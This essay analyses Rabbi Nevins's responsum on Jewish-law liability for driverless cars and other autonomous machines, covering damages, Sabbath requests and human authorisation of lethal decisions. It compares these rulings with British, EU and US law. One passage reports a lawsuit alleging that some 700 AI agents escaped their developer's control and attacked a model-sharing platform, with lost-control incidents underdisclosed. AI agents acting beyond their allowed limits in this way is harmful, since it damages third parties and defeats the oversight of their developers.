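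If the car is treated like a warned ox, its owner owes the full $10,000 even if the car is worth less. Authorities disagree about whether precautions reduce this amount. In *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 9*, Rabbi Meir holds an owner liable even if he tied the ox up or locked the gate. But Maimonides, in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Damages to Property.7.11*, rules that if the ox was guarded and still got out, the owner of a warned ox owes nothing, while the owner of an innocent ox owes half. On his view, a well-maintained car with a bad record could cost its owner less than one with a clean record. Rabbenu Asher, a later medieval authority, avoids this odd result by charging half in both cases.

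In his London lecture, Nevins distinguished a machine that its user could reasonably expect to be safe from one that had caused problems before. It is also unclear how a car would come to count as the second kind, since many cars run the same software and a fault in one may be present in all of them. The Mishnah's treatment of wolves and lions suggests that a court could treat a whole model as warned, even if a particular car had never hit anything.

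The responsum is inaccurate on damage by foot. Nevins writes that under "tooth and hoof" the owner would not owe full damages but might owe half, as with damage by any of a person's animals or possessions. In Maimonides, the owner owes full damages on the victim's land and nothing in public. Half damages apply mainly to goring and similar unexpected acts, not to property in general. They also apply to stones that an animal kicks up as it walks on someone else's land, so they might be the right sum for gravel that a car throws at a window.

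The exemption on a public street also has limits. In *Autonomous Car*, a short answer to a reader, the Israeli rabbi Abraham classifies a driverless car as either foot or a moving pit. He says the exemption for foot exists because people in the street have a duty to protect themselves, so the person responsible for the car is liable if the victim could not have done so. The owner of a parked car, who may have been asleep at home and unable to protect it, would probably get the $10,000.

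The exemption for a second force is the least secure. The precedent concerns murder, a capital offense, and Nevins allows that the person who caused the flood might still be guilty of manslaughter. A rule that spares someone execution does not show that a car accident victim should go uncompensated. The disagreement over ricocheting stones is a closer parallel, but it is unresolved.

In Meshiv's *Autonomous Vehicle with Automatic Driving*, Rabbi David Ohayon answers a question about a Tesla by comparing the car to a fire. If the car requires human supervision and the owner fails to provide it, the owner must pay for the damage, like someone who lights a fire and leaves it untended. If the car needs no supervision, the owner and operator are exempt. He adds that where civil law makes them pay, some authorities think halakhah does too, because they accepted that law by using the road. For most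 owners, this is likely to matter more than which animal halakhah compares the car to.

Nevins also finds no basis for payment under garmei, because a crash is not direct, immediate and certain. That conclusion depends on what garmei is. Grossman cites a medieval view that it is a penalty the rabbis imposed for common kinds of harm, to stop people from freely damaging each other's property. If driverless accidents became common, a court might use that reasoning to make someone pay. But Ha-Kohen, who also treated garmei as a penalty, opposed extending it beyond the cases in the Talmud.

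### When the owner reports the accident

In note 71, Nevins infers that an owner who reports an accident to the authorities might owe nothing, not even the $5,000. In the Talmud, Rav Pappa thought half-damage was compensation, and Rav Huna thought it was a fine. The law follows Rav Huna, and people who admit to something that carries a fine do not have to pay it. Sefaria's *Laws of Damages from Animals* gives a parallel case, in which a man who confesses to seducing someone's daughter must pay for her humiliation but not the fine.

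This works only if the car is like an innocent ox. Maimonides treats full damages as an ordinary debt, which confession does not cancel. Reporting the accident therefore would not help an owner whose car counted as a warned ox or fell under the category of "foot".

Even an owner who does not confess might escape the fine. Hadran's *Bava Kamma 15* explains that only courts in the Land of Israel could impose fines, so a victim in Babylonia could not collect half-damage. Victims could still keep any payment they seized or insist on a hearing in Israel, and the court could order the owner to prevent further harm. Hadran says the fine was meant to make owners watch their animals, since in theory someone with no warning should owe nothing. An exemption for those who confess might encourage owners to report accidents honestly, but it would leave the owner of the parked car with the whole repair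 bill.

### Asking a machine to work on the Sabbath

Nevins's Sabbath ruling concerns work that the user wants done. His examples include a kitchen appliance that learns how each member of the household likes their coffee, and a car service that plans trips from the family calendar. Sabbath elevators and timers avoid the problem by following a fixed schedule, but a smart machine may recognize the user, prompt them for confirmation and change what it does in response.

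Nevins considers two ways to classify the request. Under the law of agency, the machine might be a "tool in the hand of the user" because it cannot refuse, and asking it to do forbidden work would itself be forbidden. Under the law of damages, the user's part is indirect because the machine acts independently when it checks the traffic and chooses a route. But since the action follows immediately from the command, Nevins calls the request garmei and holds the user partly responsible.

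Nevins compares speaking to a machine on the Sabbath with asking a non-Jew to do the work, and treats the request as shvut, a rabbinic restriction. Typing instructions would be worse, because he considers it a form of writing, which is biblically forbidden on the Sabbath. He allows exceptions to the rabbinic restriction for illness or frailty, human dignity, and specific religious needs. For example, a driverless car could take a disabled person anywhere within the distance that halakhah allows people to travel on the Sabbath. People may not use these exceptions to order something for after the Sabbath, but they may arrange services before it begins if this does not spoil the restfulness of the day.

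Nevins could have been more lenient, since Rav Pappa permits people to have an animal do some work that they may not do themselves or have another person do, and Nevins says that asking a machine should be less of a problem than asking a person. He keeps the restriction largely because he wants the Sabbath to feel different from other days. At the lecture in London, he asked what people would lose if machines met all their needs on the Sabbath, even if no one technically broke the law.

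Orthodox opinion is divided. Grossman reports that Rabbi Eitan Kopiatzky compared a driverless car to a ship that sets out before the Sabbath. Kopiatzky saw some room for leniency, perhaps only for cars locked into a Sabbath mode, but thought a general ban might still be appropriate. Rabbi Yaakov Ariel replied that riding in a driverless car on the Sabbath breaks biblical law and publicly desecrates the day.

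### Tool or independent actor?

Nevins's treatment of garmei is more consistent than it first appears. The passenger whose driverless taxi crushes a bicycle on the Sabbath asked for the ride and got it right away, but did not ask for the collision and, if the taxi had no known fault, had no reason to expect it. It makes sense to hold the passenger partly responsible for the ride but not for the collision. Nevins bases this on how immediately the action follows from the command. He does not explicitly base it on intention, but intention gives the same result here. It also fits the courtyard case from the law of agency, which involves a theft, not an accident.

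But intention cannot settle whether the machine is a tool. In Nahmanides's example, the donkey driver wants the package to arrive just as much as the farmer wants the field plowed, but the farmer, unlike the driver, controls how the animal moves. By that test, a driverless car is not a tool even when it takes the user where the user wanted to go. Nevins seems to accept this. Soon after suggesting that a machine might be a tool in the user's hand, he concludes that autonomous machines "are not mere tools," because they gather information that the user did not supply or anticipate.

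The two descriptions are compatible if the user chooses the goal and the machine chooses how to reach it. The user is then responsible for asking for something forbidden, however the machine carries it out. Cases are harder when the user does not want any harm but asks for something that makes it likely. A passenger who tells a car to reach the airport in twenty minutes, knowing that it will speed to get there, does not intend to hit anyone. The distinction between the innocent and the warned ox is more useful here than intention, because it depends on what the owner had reason to expect.

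## Which person answers: designer, seller, owner or user

If liability stays with the principal, Nevins asks at the end of his discussion of agency, who is the principal? It could be the designer, the manufacturer, the seller or the user. In the Talmud's cases, one farmer usually owns the ox, knows its temper and lets it out of the yard. But with a driverless taxi, one company may write the software, another build the car and a third own the fleet, while the passenger only types in an address.

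Nevins says the person most responsible for the specific action should answer for it, which nearly restates the question. He adds that manufacturers and users already share responsibility for consumer products, since the manufacturer must build something reliable and the user must maintain it and follow the directions. For autonomous machines, he writes, "surely there must be a doctrine of joint or several liability."

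Suppose a court finds a car's manufacturer 70% responsible for a $10,000 accident and the car's owner 30%, and the manufacturer has gone bankrupt. Under joint liability, the victim can collect the whole $10,000 from the owner, whereas under several liability the owner pays only $3,000 and the victim bears the rest. Nevins does not choose between these rules or cite a halakhic source for either, and his final rulings never divide the cost.

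Nevins could have used a case in the Talmud, at Bava Kamma 53a, in which an ox pushes another ox into a pit that someone has dug in a public place. Rabbi Natan makes the owner of the ox that pushed and the digger of the pit pay half each. If that ox had no record of goring, its owner pays only a quarter and the digger pays three quarters, because a victim who cannot collect from one can collect from the other. A car's owner and the maker of a defective part might share a loss in the same way.

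### The hen and the string

A few months before the committee voted, Nevins tried out an answer in a sermon, *From Mishpatim to MobileEye. Who is Responsible?* He discussed a Talmudic case about a hen with a string caught on its leg that breaks things as it hops around. As he summarizes it, the owner has limited liability if nobody tied the string on. Otherwise, the person at fault for the string pays in full.

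Nevins doubts that making whoever "tied the string" pay for the damage would work in practice for a driverless car crash. The passenger, the dealership, the manufacturer and the original programmer all contributed, and having so many contributors might exempt them all. He also questions whether a programmer's link to the damage is close enough for garmei when one car out of millions fails long after the software was written. He admits that he has no firm answer, but he thinks the person closest to the action should be at least partly responsible and may then be able to sue whoever created the defect.

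This would give the victim someone to claim from right away, but it would leave a passenger to fund a lawsuit against a manufacturer that has all the evidence. If the programmer is too remote to owe the victim anything, it isn't obvious why the programmer should owe the passenger. Nevins could reply that a buyer's claim against a seller comes from the sale, not from the law of damages. However, a buyer's contract is usually with the dealer, not the programmer.

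The Talmudic passage that Nevins printed below the sermon also counts against his answer. It ends with Rav Huna's ruling about an ownerless string, under which the person who made the hazard pays, rather than the owner of the animal that carried it. If the string catches on a hen by itself, nobody pays. If a person tied it on, that person pays, because the string is like a pit that rolls along on the feet of animals. The hen's owner owes half only if the hen flings the string.

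A software fault travels with a car much as the string travels with the hen. Someone who digs a pit and leaves it open is also liable for an animal that falls in years later, so the delay that worries Nevins might not matter. However, the digger pays for injured people and animals but not for broken utensils, so this argument would help an injured cyclist more than the owner of a crushed bicycle.

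### The passenger asleep in the back

By his London lecture in July 2026, Nevins seemed less inclined to start with the closest person. The JC reports that he imagined police stopping a driverless car for speeding while its user slept in the back seat. He thought the user would have "a pretty good defence" in blaming the machine and sending the police after its engineers.

A speeding ticket is a punishment, and the sleeper might still owe compensation if the car hit someone. For accidents, Nevins distinguishes between machines with and without a record of problems, so responsibility may depend on who knew about the record. The company running a taxi fleet should know about it, but a passenger who has just hailed one of the taxis probably wouldn't. A known fault would therefore usually make the company responsible, and would make the passenger responsible only if they had also heard about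 it.

### How state law divides the burden

Britain has adopted an order of payment similar to the sermon's, except that an insurer pays first instead of the passenger. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, says that insurers will pay injured road users' civil claims under a 2018 act. That act also lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible for the accident. This avoids the main weakness of Nevins's proposal, because an insurer can afford both to pay the victim and to sue a manufacturer.

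Britain reverses the "closest person first" order for criminal liability. According to the official notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), licensed companies will be liable for how the car drives, and drivers will be immune from prosecution over its driving when the automated features are on. The government can also order companies that break the rules to compensate road users. But the system was still incomplete in September 2026, when ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) commented on a draft of the safety principles that will guide which cars the government authorizes.

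The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive places liability first on the manufacturer. It covers products, including software and AI, that go on sale after December 9, 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. A seller is liable mainly when it cannot identify the manufacturer or its own supplier. When several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. The EU has thus chosen joint liability, a question Nevins left open. The directive does not make the user liable, though national traffic law still may.

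A Florida case comes closer to Nevins's view because most of the responsibility fell on the driver, the person closest to the crash. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% for a 2019 crash in which a Tesla killed a woman and seriously injured her companion. The driver had Tesla's Autopilot on and was reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla owed roughly $43 million of the approximately $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. But the victims could sue Tesla directly, and the punitive damages made its total bill far larger than its share of the harm. Autopilot also required the driver to keep watching the road, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a sleeping taxi passenger should owe.

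In California's suit against OpenAI, the company built the system, owned it and set its task, so there is no separate user to blame. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint involves roughly 700 AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days in July. The state asks for court orders, repayment of improper gains and $2,500 for each proven violation of its unfair competition law. "Closest person first" would also point to OpenAI, but California is suing on behalf of the public, and the penalties it seeks would not compensate Hugging Face.

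Much of the case depends on what OpenAI had reason to expect. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, but had publicly disclosed only 27. According to the summary of OpenAI's reply in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company says that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it. Under the law of the warned ox, that reply would probably hurt OpenAI, because if every lab's agents escape control, each lab has more reason to expect that its own will.

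### When nobody answers

Nevins worries that technology will let people do harm that no one has to answer for. He cites lectures that Rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein gave near the end of his life, which imagined a brilliant thief who commits a perfect robbery by means so indirect that no rule about direct harm or garmei applies. Some rabbis had been lenient about the Sabbath in hard circumstances because time passes between an act and its result, or because a system works independently. Lichtenstein asked whether the same reasoning would excuse damage. He urged leading rabbis to close this gap in liability and said they already had the authority.

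The thief who sends a machine to steal may be the easier case. He wants the theft to happen, so under Isserles's view of agency he would be liable, much as the owner of a courtyard is. It is harder to decide who is responsible for an accident that nobody wanted, caused by a fault that no one person created.

Nevins also draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose book *The Imperative of Responsibility* appeared in German in 1979. Jonas argued that earlier ethicists dealt with people's immediate effects on one another and assumed that people could not damage the earth itself or harm future generations. Since technology has given people that power, he thought their responsibility had to grow with it. His principle would put most of the responsibility for a driverless car's crash on the company, because it can change the software in every car it has sold, while the passenger has almost no power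 over the crash despite being closest to it.

Nevins takes from Lichtenstein the suggestion that rabbis should perhaps be lenient about ritual, which is between people and God, and stricter about actions that harm others. He is lenient in his Sabbath ruling, which puts requests to machines under the mildest kind of ban, but he does not apply the stricter standard to damages, concluding that even a penalty for harm done by one's autonomous machine would be unjustified. To be consistent, he would have to revise that conclusion, at least for companies that could have prevented the harm.

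### Requiring a human decision

Nevins's main safeguard is to require a person to make the decision. In his second ruling, he says that only humans have the right and responsibility to make life-and-death decisions, and that they must authorize lethal actions "whether in transportation, medicine or in warfare." He still held this view in 2026, when he said in London that a human needs to be "in the mix" whenever a life is at stake, because humans feel responsible and others can hold them responsible.

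The safeguard should work best in medicine, where there is often time to ask a doctor. If a program recommends withdrawing a treatment, the doctor can examine the patient and refuse.

Nevins would prefer that armies not use autonomous weapons against people at all, though he accepts systems that attack objects such as missiles or malware. Where armies do have weapons that can target people, he wants the laws of war to require specific human permission for each attack. Otherwise, he warns, there will be an "accountability gap", and commanders might unleash the weapons without fear of being held responsible. He also does not want a machine to decide whether lesser force would be enough. Under the Jewish law of self-defense, which he cites, a defender may kill an attacker but is liable for the death if lesser force would have sufficed.

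Nadav Berman, whose work Nevins read in draft, makes a fuller argument in *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), which compares two biblical killings. When King Saul orders his guards to kill the priests of Nob, they refuse, and he has to find someone else. Autonomous weapons would remove that check. King David has Uriah killed through a chain of people and then speaks as if the sword had struck Uriah by chance, but the prophet Nathan holds David personally responsible. Berman notes that the sage Shammai cited Nathan's rebuke in a Talmudic debate about agency to show that someone who sends an agent to kill is responsible for the killing. But Shammai was arguing against the majority view, so the story is better evidence of David's guilt than of his legal liability.

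Military strategists object that an army that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. Nevins accepts that this is a real disadvantage and sees it as a reason to keep autonomous weapons out of arsenals. In his London lecture, he described the same pressure in a war where each side learned to jam the signals between drones and their pilots, so both sides gave the drones their own maps and targeting software and let them operate on their own. Nevins asked what would happen if the target, a troop carrier in an empty field, had since driven into a town full of children. A pilot who has lost contact with the drone can't call off the attack. The example also blurs his distinction between objects and people, because a troop carrier is an object with people inside.

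### Who decides in a crash?

For cars, Nevins proposes a rule with three steps:

1. If there is a risk of collision, the car should avoid danger to everyone nearby by swerving, slowing down or speeding up.
2. If a collision is unavoidable, the car should avoid killing or badly injuring anyone, even at the cost of damage to property.
3. If someone may die whatever the car does, it should put its own occupants first, while doing all it can to reduce the danger to pedestrians.

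He adds that humans should be consulted in any life-or-death situation, unless the delay would endanger life. In a crash it nearly always would, because a car at 30 miles an hour covers 44 feet every second, and a passenger would have to wake up, understand the question and choose. The exception therefore applies in almost every case that the third step covers.

If a human authorized what the car does, that person did so by setting its priorities months or years earlier. This might be an engineer, an executive who approved the software or a regulator who licensed it. If the car learned its behavior from data, perhaps nobody wrote those priorities down, but somebody still tested the car and allowed it on the road.

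Nevins's doubt about the programmer has much less force when a car protects its passenger at a pedestrian's expense. In the sermon he had in mind an algorithm that malfunctions in one unit out of millions. This car may be doing exactly what its designers intended, and every car with the same software would do the same. The link between their decision and the death is clear, even if it isn't immediate. Governments may share this responsibility. The draft British principles include protecting vulnerable road users, which may be hard to reconcile with putting a car's occupants first.

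### Blaming the nearest human

Requiring a human supervisor can also create a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened.

After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that its software had detected her more than five seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been looking at a phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber. The driver was at fault, but so was Uber, for leaving one bored person as the last safeguard against its software's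 mistakes. The public may also tend to blame the driver. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human and an automated system share control of a car and both make mistakes, people blame the human more.

Supervision is harder still when one person is responsible for many machines. In the Hugging Face attack, nobody could have checked every action of the 700 agents as it happened. California avoided the crumple zone in that case by suing OpenAI's corporate entities and not an employee who was on duty.

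Nevins does not discuss this objection in the responsum, but his treatment of unintended harm partly answers it. He says the rule that people must pay even for unintended harm assumes they had control. If the risk was very low and the process was outside their control, he would not hold them liable. On that principle, a supervisor who had two seconds to overrule a machine, or no information to judge it by, should not take the blame. Responsibility would go back to the people who designed the job that way. Masorti Judaism reports that in London he called for "meaningful" human responsibility, which also suggests that formally naming someone as responsible is not enough.

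Berman proposes that at least two soldiers be present whenever an army uses an offensive drone. The second soldier might make a careless or cruel decision less likely, but only if the soldiers are able to stop the drone.

The objection is stronger against the sermon's rule of "closest person first", because in a moral crumple zone the blame also falls on whoever is closest. Nevins could limit his rule to people who had a real chance to prevent the harm. That would excuse the sleeping passenger and the overwhelmed supervisor, but in many accidents only the company would be left to pay, and Nevins has not yet explained how halakhah would require it to.
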